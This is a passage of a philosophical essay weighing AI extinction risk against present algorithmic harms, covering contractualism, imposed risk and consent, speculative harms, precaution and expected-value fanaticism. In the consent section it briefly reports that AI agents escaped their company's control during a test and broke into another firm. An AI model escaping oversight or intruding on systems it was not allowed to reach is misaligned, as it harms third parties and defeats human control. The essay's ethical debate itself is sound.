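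The point about ignorance applies to the families too. If the algorithm will screen three million families and nobody knows which 30,000 it will get wrong, each family faces a 1% chance of ruin. Their claims are then only 100 times as strong as the claims to the AI project, rather than 10,000 times. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* offers a way to avoid this result by discounting complaints for objective risk but not for ignorance. On this view, if the families' records already determine whom the algorithm will flag, each of the 30,000 has a full-strength claim, even if nobody can yet identify them.

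AI ethics critics have another reason to be wary of the ex ante approach. Suppose the fraud detector's 30,000 victims were a random sample of the 1,030,000 people it affects. Each person would have about a 3% chance of losing 30 points of well-being and a 97% chance of gaining one, for an average gain of about 0.1 points. On Frick's reasoning, officials could justify the detector to everyone, including its eventual victims. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante approach also can't explain why the victims of risky social practices are owed compensation. In the Dutch scandal, parents without Dutch nationality could complain ex ante because their prospects were worse from the start. Parents who were simply unlucky could not, but almost everyone thinks the state owes them something too.

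Frick concedes that people's prospects don't always settle what to do. If rescuing Jones meant leaving a thousand miners at greater risk, about twenty of them would die as a result, and Frick thinks that at some such number the company should let Jones die, because concern for overall well-being would override the contractualist verdict. Rüger finds this ad hoc, since the ex post theorist could make the same appeal whenever her own theory gave a bad answer. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, similarly finds that the ex ante approach handles many conflicts between saving the most people and saving those most at risk, but doubts that it can match every moral intuition. A funder who accepts Frick's concession has to decide whether 80,000 expected deaths are enough to override the families' claims.

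### Catastrophes that kill everyone or no one

Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, argues that neither approach supports spending on this kind of risk. In her example, a philanthropist can pay either for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or for AI security research that halves a one-in-a-million risk that everyone in a country of 100 million people will die. The research saves 50 lives in expectation but, like the funder's AI project, it will either save everyone or make no difference.

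Ex ante, each citizen gains a five-in-ten-million chance of escaping death, far less than each patient gains. To test whether such small claims can add up against large ones, Curran imagines Harry, who sees a child choking across a road with poor visibility. If Harry crosses, he runs a very small risk of being killed by a car. Most people think he must cross, and Curran infers from this that a tiny risk of death doesn't count against someone else's large risk, just as a headache doesn't. Ex post, every citizen has a complaint of death, but Arthur must discount each one by 99.99995%. He can't justify himself to the patients by saying that other people would have died if he had treated them, because he is almost sure that nobody would have.

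Curran gives future people the same claims as anyone else, so her argument doesn't depend on their counting for less. She concludes that these claims are weak because nobody can help distant people with much certainty. She admits that this conclusion could be a reason to doubt her premises. The same reasoning implies that a government should often pay for ten operations before it pays for protection against rare natural disasters. Curran thinks a plausible moral theory must at least allow such protection, and must also forbid running over one man to spare any number of train passengers a delay. She suggests that perhaps no theory can consistently do both.

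Her ex post argument has another awkward consequence. Imagine two diseases that each give all eight billion people a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. The first kills people independently, so it will kill about 80,000. The second has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone and otherwise kills no one. Under the discounted ex post approach, victims of the first disease have strong claims and victims of the second have very weak ones, although everyone has the same stake in preventing either disease. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the same expected number of separate deaths would rank the two the other way.

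Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, objects to a different step in the longtermist argument. Greaves and MacAskill argue that moral constraints give way when the stakes are high enough, as when someone lies to a murderer to save ten people. Heikkinen replies that the example works because each of the ten has more at stake than the murderer. The same reasoning would not justify leaving one person to die to prevent every broken fingernail in history, because no individual would have much at stake, however large the total benefit. On this view, a donor with $1 million should give it to about a thousand extremely poor households rather than spend it on a very small chance of helping a vast number of future people.

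Greaves and MacAskill had argued in reply to this sort of objection that someone who votes, reduces her carbon footprint or fights in a just war also gives any one person only a tiny expected benefit. Yet she may have a duty to do it. Heikkinen answers that small benefits can create a duty when nothing weightier competes with them, but a voter who passes a dying man on the way to the polling station should stop to help him, even if she misses the vote.

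The answer is fair, but Heikkinen also adopts Frick's concession and its assumption that the long-term project's expected value is higher "but not by an overwhelmingly large amount". Longtermists claim that the advantage is overwhelming, so a pluralist who lets very large totals override individual claims could end up agreeing with them. Heikkinen's objection is more effective if the advantage is modest, or if totals may never override the strongest claim.

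Even if Curran is right about everything, limits on aggregation count against small reductions in risk, not against all work on AI catastrophe. Suppose Evan Hubinger is right that AI has at least a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, and suppose an agreement between governments would halve that chance. The agreement would cut each living person's chance of death by at least five percentage points. If ruin is a tenth as bad as death, a claim to a five-point cut is half as strong as a family's claim to escape certain ruin, which is probably close enough for the number of claims on each side to matter. A government deciding whether to sign the agreement could weigh eight billion such claims against the families' 30,000.

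### Risks that nobody agreed to

The funder is only deciding whom to help, but an AI company that builds a dangerous system creates the risk, so a right could bind it directly.

Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, points it at his sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The gun clicks, and she never finds out. Most people think he has wronged her, although she has suffered no injury. In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), Sven Ove Hansson accounts for such cases by giving everyone a prima facie right not to have others expose them to risks of harm, which holds unless there is a good enough reason to override it. In *Imposing Risk* (2017), John Oberdiek explains why the exposure matters even when nothing happens. Someone who hides traps in a field takes away a walker's safe routes, even if she misses every trap. An AI system that might kill everyone would be an extreme case,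 because nobody could avoid it by going somewhere else on Earth.

The sleeping neighbour's loss is harder to identify, because the man disrupted none of her plans. If she learned about it the next day, she would surely think she had a grievance of her own as well as a reason to call the police, though a sceptic could say that he was wicked without having wronged her. AI ethics critics already say that surveillance can wrong people in a similar way. A benefits office that marks a family as suspicious because of their nationality can wrong them even if no official ever opens the file.

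Jacob Coxon's charge against Anthropic and OpenAI has the same form. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its general knowledge, and Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade* adds that he called Anthropic's approach a "hubristic gamble" which people shouldn't settle on a company's internal chat system. As an argument about rights, the charge would be:

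1. The companies are exposing everyone to a serious risk of death.
2. The people exposed have not agreed to it.
3. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their agreement, unless there is a special justification.
4. The companies have no such justification.
5. So they are already wronging people, even if the catastrophe never comes.

These steps don't involve future generations or adding up lives, so one person in a remote village could make the same complaint on her own behalf.

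### Whether every risk would be forbidden

The third premise needs its exception because nearly everything people do, including driving and cooking, puts somebody at risk. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, objects that if non-aggregative principles covered ordinary risky conduct, they would rule out all action. Defenders of these principles cannot easily limit them to harm that is certain, since even a gun aimed at someone's head may misfire.

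Hansson answers that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but each also gets to drive, and pedestrians get ambulances and food deliveries. Building superintelligence does not obviously pass this test. The villager imposes no comparable risk on the company's shareholders, and nobody has guaranteed her a share of the benefits. The fraud algorithm fails for much the same reason, because people who never claim benefits save money while claimants bear all the risk of a false accusation.

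Regulators also set numerical limits. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed that a member of the public should face no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year from an industrial risk imposed in society's wider interest. It considered 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable. Hubinger's estimate of at least 10% in a decade is about 1% a year, a hundred times the upper limit. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 100,000 over the decade can apply the same standards and find the risk acceptable. That person and Hubinger disagree about a factual claim, the first premise of Coxon's argument.

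The companies could also dispute the fourth premise. Coxon says that Anthropic understands the danger but believes someone less careful will get there first if it stops. People usually can't excuse a wrong by saying that somebody else would have done it. But if Anthropic's participation makes everyone safer, it can tell each person that it has improved her chances, as Frick's doctor can. However, the company has a large financial interest in believing that it does. Coxon holds that anyone who wants to shorten the time available for making AI safe should first be far more certain that no safer path exists.

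Another possible justification is Bostrom's argument that launching superintelligence could lengthen the average person's life despite the risk. If that held for each individual, the launch would be in everyone's interest, and the ex ante approach would favour it. But Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery, and a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even when the operation would probably save her life. A right that depends on consent is therefore stricter than Frick's version of contractualism. No company can get individual consent from eight billion people, and if one refusal were enough to stop a project, nobody could build an airport. Consent would therefore have to be collective in some form, which raises the question of who may give it.

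Mogensen (2022) discusses a partial substitute in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*. Some philosophers argue that people choosing for others under uncertainty should follow those others' attitudes to risk, or be cautious if they don't know what those attitudes are. This would count against a launch that most people would be afraid to risk. But the same rule may weaken the case for preventing extinction, since humanity's survival also carries serious risks.

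### Common ground on consent

The two groups are closer on imposed risk than on most of the other values in dispute. "Stochastic Parrots" calls for people whom AI already harms to have a say in what companies build, and Coxon makes a similar demand for everyone a catastrophe could kill. But many critics reject his description of the danger, and if the danger doesn't exist, companies aren't imposing it on anyone. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* recalls that Emily Bender called AI doomerism a form of hype in 2023. It also reports that when someone asked Timnit Gebru to debunk an account of AI agents running out of control, she compared it to explaining that the Cookie Monster isn't real.

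Safety researchers don't all accept the principle either. A strict utilitarian can use Coxon's phrase to win an argument and still approve of the gamble if expected total well-being is high enough. One test of whether someone treats consent as a real constraint is to ask whether a company may take a 5% risk of killing everyone if the benefits of success would raise that expected total. A utilitarian who accepts those figures has to say yes, but someone who believes in a right against imposed risk can still say no.

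Smaller cases are easier to agree on. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the company's control during a test and broke into Hugging Face, another technology company, where nobody had agreed to take part. Bender and Gebru can object to the lack of consent without believing in superintelligence, and Coxon can object for the same reason.

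## What claim a harm has before it has happened

A realised harm has already happened to identifiable people. A family that a benefits office has wrongly accused, for example, can show what happened to them. A speculative harm is a possible harm with no close precedent, and people judge its likelihood more by argument than by observed cases. AI ethics critics often dismiss the danger of an AI system escaping human control as speculative, and nobody can point to a person killed by such a system.

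People who call a harm speculative may mean that the evidence for it is weak, that it has no victim yet (or none anyone can name), or that paying attention to it is objectionable in itself. A perfect forecaster who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at exactly 10% would settle the complaint about evidence. Someone could still say that actual victims come first, or that talk of extinction does harm, and those claims are at least partly about values.

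Both of the funder's projects deal with harms that haven't happened. The algorithm hasn't yet accused the 30,000 families, so a funder who protects them is also acting on a forecast. That forecast is much better supported than the other project's, because other benefits offices have run similar systems and accused people wrongly.

### Weak evidence

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. People who work on AI instead give personal estimates, known as p(doom). Some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. The figures in New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes, periods and conditions. In a 2023 survey, the median expert gave a 5% chance that superintelligence, if anyone achieved it, would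 cause extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years. Geoffrey Hinton gives 10% for extinction within 30 years without strong regulation. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives 10–25% for something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization".

The scenarios are also vague. Zuckerman (2026) recounts in *Public Media vs. P(dystopia)* that Jacob Coxon struggled when a New York Times interviewer asked him how AI could extinguish humanity. Coxon called it a tough question and suggested that a future model might hack a military drone and use it to kill people, which is far short of human extinction.

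Safety researchers often reply that a chess beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat him. That's true, and a detailed story is always less probable than the general claim it illustrates. But the beginner's confidence comes from thousands of earlier games between strong and weak players, and we have no such record of humans against a superintelligence. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* calls for careful scrutiny of the pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind the numbers. A safety researcher can accept that demand without changing her values.

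### Victims nobody can name

Hardly anyone can believe the simplest version of the complaint about victims, that a harm has no claim on anyone until it happens. If engineers find that a dam will burst within the year and drown about a hundred people in the town below, the town should repair it, even though nobody has drowned yet and nobody knows who would.

A more plausible version is that identified victims take priority over statistical ones, people who will be harmed but whom nobody can identify in advance. The economist Thomas Schelling drew this contrast in 1968, observing that the public will send money for one little girl who needs an operation, but few people weep over a hospital budget cut that will slightly raise the number of preventable deaths.

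In August 2010, a collapse at the San José mine in Chile trapped 33 men underground. The rescue took 69 days and cost, by common estimates, about $20 million, or roughly $600,000 per man. Suppose spending the same money on mine inspections would have prevented 66 deaths over the next ten years. Almost nobody would have left the men in the mine to pay for the inspections.

Johann Frick's argument for favouring the trapped men is that each has a far stronger claim than any miner whom the inspections would make slightly safer. The bioethicist Albert Jonsen named the urge to save visibly endangered people the "rule of rescue" in 1986, and some of its defenders say that a society which lets such people die when it could save them tells everyone else that they too are expendable. Rescue can also be more certain to work than prevention, but that is a reason to favour any reliable project, including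 a reliable inspection programme.

The main objection is that statistical victims are real people who have not been identified yet. Suppose 10,000 miners must decide, before any accident, how to spend the $20 million, and 33 of them, picked by chance, will be trapped. A rescue fund lowers each miner's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, and inspections lower it by 0.66, so every miner has reason to choose inspections. Yet after the roof falls in, reasoning from each person's prospects favours spending the money on the trapped miners, which overturns the policy that the same reasoning supported before the accident.

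Public sympathy is also a poor guide to who deserves help. In 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people gave more to a named hungry child than to a cause described in statistics. When the researchers told them about this tendency, they gave less to the child and no more to the others. (A replication by Maximilian Maier and colleagues in 2023 didn't find the original effect, so it may be weaker than its fame suggests.)

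AI ethics critics have a particular reason to be careful about favoring identified victims over statistical ones, because algorithms often produce statistical victims. Suppose that a biased hiring tool rejects 1,000 women when a fair one would have rejected 900. 100 women missed an interview because of the bias, but nobody may ever be able to say which 100. If unidentified victims had a weaker claim, these women would have a weaker claim too.

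An AI catastrophe that killed everyone doesn't fit the distinction well either. If it happened soon, its victims would include nearly everyone alive now, and anyone could name a few of them. But nobody knows whether it will happen. So the funder who protects the families because they are "real" victims is probably relying on the catastrophe's low probability rather than on who its victims are.

### Nordmann's "if" and "then"

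The best-known argument against paying attention to speculative harms comes from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's *If and Then* (2007), which is about nanotechnology and human enhancement but takes one of its examples from AI. Nordmann describes a habit of reasoning that starts with a possible technology ("if we could conquer ageing") and ends with a demand for action now ("then anyone who objects to the research is complicit in murder"). In his words, "an imagined future overwhelms the present" when the speaker, partway through, stops treating the technology as a mere possibility.

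He has three objections to this habit:

- It is credulous. Nobody has shown that the "if" is likely, and the sentence works by making people forget to ask.
- It is wasteful. Ethical concern is a scarce resource, and hours spent on immortality are hours not spent on existing treatments such as deep-brain stimulation, which already alters patients' moods.
- It is unintelligible. People can't really imagine being something other than what they are, so they can't judge whether a radically altered human being would be an improvement.

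Nordmann contrasts this with global warming. He says people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it rather than skipping ahead to the ethics of life underwater.

Nordmann's AI example is a 2006 passage by Nick Bostrom. Bostrom wrote that assuming artificial intelligence to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and that it was therefore important to consider intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann accuses him of inferring equal probability from a lack of certainty. The wording does suggest that inference, but Bostrom concluded only that people should consider the possibility. That conclusion has held up better than Nordmann's description of the possibility as "something that remains incredible".

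Nordmann also gives a test for reasonable extrapolation. He says ethicists needn't judge how plausible a scenario is if they can see that it is used to justify research that someone is currently funding. Superintelligence now passes that test, because several of the largest AI companies say openly that they are trying to build it. He would still want ethicists to ask what the vision requires of people today, and why anyone should accept that, instead of planning for life after it comes true. Emily Bender asks AI companies much the same questions, and so does Coxon, from the other side.

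The argument therefore applies to some safety work more than to the rest. A philosopher drafting a constitution for a galaxy of digital minds is doing what Nordmann complained about, but a researcher who tests whether an existing model deceives its supervisors is studying present technology, even if she does so because she fears later models.

### Roache's reply

Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann and others in "Ethics, Speculation, and Values" (2008). If ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, she argued, science would advance without ethical guidance, and some of the most important ethical projects would have to stop. She thinks the issue of speculation is a distraction, and that people should direct their efforts to whatever is most valuable, which will sometimes be a remote danger. By ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a severe enough danger is worth preparing for even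 when it's very unlikely.

Others have defended speculation for what it reveals about the present. In *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, Michelfelder (2011) draws on the history of environmental ethics to argue that speculation can bring out overlooked values and let people raise questions that would otherwise go unasked. In *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, whose examples include artificial wombs, Johnson and Romanis (2023) warn that demanding practical impact from all bioethics may wrongly restrict speculative work. Ethicists who wait for the first birth from an artificial womb before studying the technology will have little influence on its design.

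Roache is right that being speculative is not in itself a reason to ignore something. But her alternative, directing attention to whatever is most valuable, is less neutral than it looks. It is close to maximising expected value, which many critics reject. It also favours whoever can describe the largest stakes, and Nordmann worried that people who hear a vivid enough description of a consequence stop checking whether its premise is true.

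Both assume that attention is limited, which is partly a question of fact. If a parliamentary committee has 100 hours for AI and spends 60 of them on extinction, only 40 remain for welfare algorithms and surveillance. But alarm about extinction may also lead the committee to schedule 300 hours. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* is hostile to the extinction debate, yet concedes that the alarm of 2026 has led more lawmakers to talk seriously about regulation and prompted new action in states and cities. That is some evidence that concern about extinction doesn't simply take attention away from present harms, although it doesn't show whether the resulting laws will help anyone AI is harming now.

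### Stilgoe and the "future fantasy"

Jack Stilgoe's warning about a "future fantasy", which Prospect quotes, is more about power than about hours. If regulators build rules around such a fantasy, he writes, "we lose sight of where the real power lies". One can set out his argument as follows:

1. The superintelligence that people fear is a fantasy.
2. Rules designed for it would regulate an imagined machine.
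3. The power that needs regulating belongs to the companies that make and sell today's systems.
4. So such rules would leave that power untouched.

The first step of Stilgoe's argument is a factual claim, and the second depends on which rules regulators write. A law that applied only once a model passed some test of superhuman ability would do nothing for a family falsely accused of fraud. But independent audits, whistleblower protection and liability for damage would restrain the companies now, whatever anyone expects of later models. Stilgoe's argument is strongest against laws with a superhuman-ability threshold, and it would be a good argument against them even if superintelligence were coming.

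*The Other AIs* makes a similar point about responsibility. It calls superintelligence an "accountability sink", meaning that people can shift blame onto it until nobody is held responsible. The more people discuss what the technology might decide to do, the less they discuss what its makers are choosing to do. If a company's agents break into another firm, the company would certainly prefer that people discuss the agents' cunning rather than its own security. But warnings of extinction don't have to excuse anyone, since Coxon's accusation was aimed at the companies and their choices.

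Talking Points Memo's *Monitoring the AI Apocalypse* goes furthest, calling the extinction debate a big distraction and saying that whether the predictions are true is "almost beside the point". Taken literally, this is very hard to defend, since no plausible amount of distraction is as bad as a 10% chance of extinction. The piece makes more sense as a complaint about emphasis, since it also asks for more attention to disasters short of extinction. One possibility it relays, a war with AI systems on both sides, is also a speculative harm.

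### How much evidence is enough

The complaint about evidence is purely factual until somebody says that the evidence is too weak to act on. In "The Scientist *Qua* Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that no evidence proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

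Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists needn't accept any hypothesis, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to others. Rudner had anticipated this reply, answering that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%. In 2000, Heather Douglas added that scientists make such judgements long before the final report. In her example, pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of rat livers, from a study of the industrial pollutant dioxin, because some growths were borderline. A pathologist who calls the borderline growths cancerous will raise more false alarms but miss fewer dangers than one who calls them harmless. Somebody reading an AI model's output faces the same choice when she can't tell whether a false statement was a deception or a mistake.

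Douglas argues that values may help decide how much evidence to demand, but they can't take the place of evidence. Disliking technology billionaires gives a critic no reason to think their forecasts are false, and devoting a career to preventing catastrophe gives a researcher no reason to think one is likely.

A simple rule shows how values affect the standard. If acting costs C whether or not the danger is real, and would avert a loss of L if it is, then it is worth acting when

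p × L > C

where p is the probability that the danger is real. The required probability is therefore C/L. The figures in the table are invented. In the first two rows, the algorithm will ruin 1,000 families if it is faulty. In the last two, a pause in AI development removes a tenth of the risk that everyone dies.

| Decision | Cost of acting | Loss averted if the danger is real | Act if the probability is above |
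|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a fraud algorithm, counting each ruined family as €50,000 | €10 million | €50 million | 20% |
| The same, counting each ruined family as €1 million | €10 million | €1 billion | 1% |
| Pause AI, if the delay to new medicines costs 1 million lives | 1 million deaths | 800 million deaths | 0.125% |
| The same, if the delay costs 40 million lives | 40 million deaths | 800 million deaths | 5% |

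Suppose two officials agree there is a 10% chance that the algorithm is faulty. The one who counts a family's ruin as a €50,000 harm will say there isn't enough evidence to suspend it, and the one who counts it as €1 million will say there is plenty. They disagree about how bad it is to ruin a family, though they sound as if they disagree about the algorithm. The difference between the last two rows is a forecast about medicine. Someone who puts the danger at 1% should support the pause in the third row and oppose it in the fourth, even though their values are the same in both.

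Some of the argument over extinction may resemble the two officials' disagreement. A safety researcher sets a low threshold for acting on a warning because missing a real one could lead to everyone's death. An AI ethics critic may set a high threshold, partly because she thinks a false alarm also does harm if it gives companies prestige and leaves their present conduct unregulated. This difference won't matter to anyone who puts the probability of extinction below 1 in a million, as many critics seem to.

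### Precaution and its victims

Under a precautionary principle, people should act before they have proof of harm. The 1992 Rio Declaration states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Nearly everyone in the AI dispute could accept this modest version. Stronger versions forbid building something until whoever wants to build it has shown that it is safe.

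A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, comes close to the stronger kind. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. The commentary points out that AI scientists aren't claiming to have calculated the risk from superintelligence and found it negligible. (Rudner used the same episode, wondering how high a probability of safety the bomb's designers had demanded.) The contrast is fair, but the physicists had a theory from which to calculate. Nobody has one for superintelligence, so a rule requiring such a calculation would amount to a ban.

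Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precaution also harms people. Banning a pesticide may cause hunger, and delaying a drug may kill patients who needed it. A principle that forbids every step that might cause serious harm therefore forbids both acting and not acting. Sunstein thinks people find such a principle helpful only because they notice some of the dangers and overlook the rest.

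Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that the same AI systems that could help somebody design a deadly virus might also help develop vaccines against it, so a ban might remove protection along with the danger. New Humanist adds that frightened democracies reach for emergency powers and suspend freedoms. How much a ban would hold back medicine depends on what it covers. Prospect's example of a real success is AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind model that does one thing very well, which is predict the shapes of proteins. A treaty against superintelligence could still allow such models.

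In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue the principle by limiting it to cases that meet conditions adapted from John Rawls. People should choose the option with the best worst outcome when they have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about what they might gain by taking the risk, and find that the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. The bad outcomes must also be realistic, or people would have to guard against anything they could imagine.

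Advanced AI meets Gardiner's condition about probabilities, and extinction is plainly unacceptable. It is much less clear that people care little about the gains, since a patient with an incurable disease may care about little else. The principle also requires the danger to be realistic, but the two groups already disagree about whether it is, and the principle can't settle that. Sunstein himself is close to Gardiner on one point, since he accepts a narrower rule against catastrophe for cases where nobody can assign probabilities, as long as people also consider the drawbacks of the precautions.

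### One standard for both sides

AI ethics critics have often warned of harms before they happened, so any objection to early warnings would apply to them too. "Stochastic Parrots" came out well over a year before ChatGPT and warned that extremists could use language models to mass-produce persuasive text. That warning was largely a forecast at the time, and the paper's admirers praise it for coming early.

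Critics make forecasts too. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants people to think less about p(doom) and more about "P(dystopia)", and he worries especially that governments will use AI surveillance to stay in power. Zuckerman, who reports this, has his own dystopia, which concerns the news, and he finds it much easier to describe than Coxon found extinction. In tests by public broadcasters, 45% of AI systems' answers about the news had significant problems, and 20% contained outdated information or a serious fabrication. More than two-thirds of Google searches now end without a click, so news sites lose the visitors their advertising depends on. Zuckerman suspects that the answers will get worse as the supply of journalism shrinks.

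The first links in this chain rest on measurements, which makes it more like Nordmann's example of global warming than like cryonics. The last link is a prediction that could be wrong if AI companies paid for reporting or people returned to newspapers. Critics are entitled to warn about it anyway. But because this harm also lies in the future, their objection to extinction scenarios has to be that the evidence is worse or that the warning serves the wrong people.

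Some safety researchers also reason from a possible harm as if it were certain. A contributor's essay in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) argues that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. That is true, but if the chance of extinction is 10%, there is a 90% chance that those efforts will matter a great deal. To show that reducing the risk of extinction should be an overriding priority, the essay would need to compare what each kind of work would achieve.

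A safety researcher who believes in AI takeover based on an argument, but won't believe that chatbots are damaging public debate without a controlled trial, also needs to justify the difference. The size of the loss can justify acting on a lower probability of takeover, but it doesn't make the argument for takeover stronger evidence. If an argument without a trial can raise her estimate in one case, it should be able to in the other. Nobody seems to have measured how common this double standard is. Asking researchers in both groups to estimate the probability of each harm they worry about or dismiss, how bad it would be, and the downsides of acting to prevent it could help reveal the double standard.

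## Distrust of expected-value calculation

The usual way to weigh a possible harm is to multiply how likely it is by how bad it would be. Nick Bostrom did this in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), and his result has become the standard example for people who distrust the method. He supposed that humanity never leaves Earth and that a billion people live there at any one time for another billion years. If each person lives a century, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. He concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives.

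The multiplication is correct. A millionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁸, so

10⁹ lives per century × 10⁷ centuries × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

Bostrom's estimate is large almost entirely because of the number of centuries it covers. He assumes a population only an eighth of today's, and if the future lasted a single century, the same cut in risk would save ten lives in expectation.

Bostrom also gave a 1% chance to a future with 10⁵⁴ years of digital life. He calculated that reducing existential risk by only 10⁻²⁰ would then be worth 10²⁰ lives. At a hundred years per life, his inputs actually give 10³⁰ lives, which is ten billion times his figure, but the correction does not change how readers understand the argument.

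Some critics think expected-value calculations give bad answers when they multiply tiny probabilities by enormous stakes. Others think the probabilities are made up, or that calculation is a bad way to make decisions about AI risk even when the inputs are sound.

### Tiny chances of enormous rewards

In a 2009 story by Bostrom, based on an idea of Eliezer Yudkowsky's, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet anyway. He promises to come back the next day and repay Pascal by magic. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in a quadrillion, so the mugger offers him a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected reward is a thousand happy days, and Pascal hands over the wallet. The mugger can outweigh any probability Pascal names, however small, by offering a large enough reward.

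Pascal could reply that bigger promises are less believable, so the probability should fall as fast as the reward grows. That may deal with muggers, but it helps less when the reward depends on how the universe works. In *In defense of fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2022) imagines a donor who can either save one person from malaria for certain or pay for research into computers made of positronium, an exotic kind of atom. The research has a minuscule chance of allowing blissful minds to go on living indefinitely. However small that chance is, the research has the higher expected value. In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that this ranking is right, and that any tiny chance of a large enough good outweighs a modest good that is certain.

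Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show why fanaticism is hard to avoid in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2021). A woman on her deathbed holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and works 99.9% of the time. He then offers a hundred years at 99.8%, and so on. Each swap looks worth taking because it multiplies the years by ten and barely lowers the odds. After 50,000 swaps, her ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

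If she was right to make every swap and ended up with the better ticket, she is reckless, because she gave up a sure thing for almost no chance of something vast. If she should have stopped somewhere, she is timid, because at that point she turns down an enormous gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. If she says that every swap was an improvement but the last ticket is worse than the first, she gives up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas proved that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of these three faults.

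Timidity probably sounds the least bad of the three. One way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value, so that each extra good life adds a little less than the one before. Wilkinson objects that our choices would then depend on remote events that we can't affect, such as how people lived in ancient Egypt. For example, let N billion good lives, past and future, have a total value of N/(N + 100), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. A planner must choose between ten billion more good lives for certain and a 15% chance of 100 billion more. If 60 billion of the people who have already lived had good lives, the certain option is slightly better. If 80 billion did, the gamble is. She would need to consult an Egyptologist before deciding what to do about the future. (Jeffrey Russell and Zachary Goodsell have raised objections to this argument, which Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*,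 tries to answer.)

A simpler way to be timid is to ignore any probability below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. The funder's AI project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a difference, so under this rule she should ignore it. But if 10,000 funders each had a project like hers and followed the rule, together they would leave in place a ten-percentage-point risk of extinction that they could have removed.

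Few people accept everything that expected-value reasoning implies, but Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who gave money to AI safety, came close. In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. With a few caveats, Bankman-Fried said he would play, and keep playing double or nothing. After ten rounds, the expected number of Earths is 1.22, and the chance that anything is left is about 1 in 840.

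Most of the argument over AI catastrophe doesn't depend on fanaticism. Evan Hubinger puts the risk above 10% within a decade, and a 10% chance of death is high enough to worry about without being a fanatic. One person's work may have only a tiny chance of preventing the catastrophe, but a seat belt also has only a tiny chance of saving its wearer on any one journey. Fanaticism becomes a serious issue when a project is worth funding only if the donor counts 10¹⁶ future lives, rather than just the eight billion people alive now. Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk would save 80 of the people alive now in expectation.

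### Where the percentages come from

Hubinger's claim about the size of the danger depends on his estimate being reliable. The newsletter Big Technology argued in September 2026 that the risk of AI killing humanity is "completely unquantifiable". In its view, staff at AI companies who put the risk at 10% or more are guessing, and the percentage only makes the guess look like mathematics.

That is a fair description, but officials who refuse to name a probability still have to decide how much to spend. Suppose the American government could spend $1 billion on a programme that would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe killing all 330 million Americans. If a life is valued at $7 million, rejecting the programme makes sense only if the risk is below about 1 in 1.2 million. An official who calls the risk unquantifiable and rejects the programme is acting as if she had quantified it and found it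 negligible. *Big Technology* doesn't go that far, since it adds that dismissing the fears completely would be unwise.

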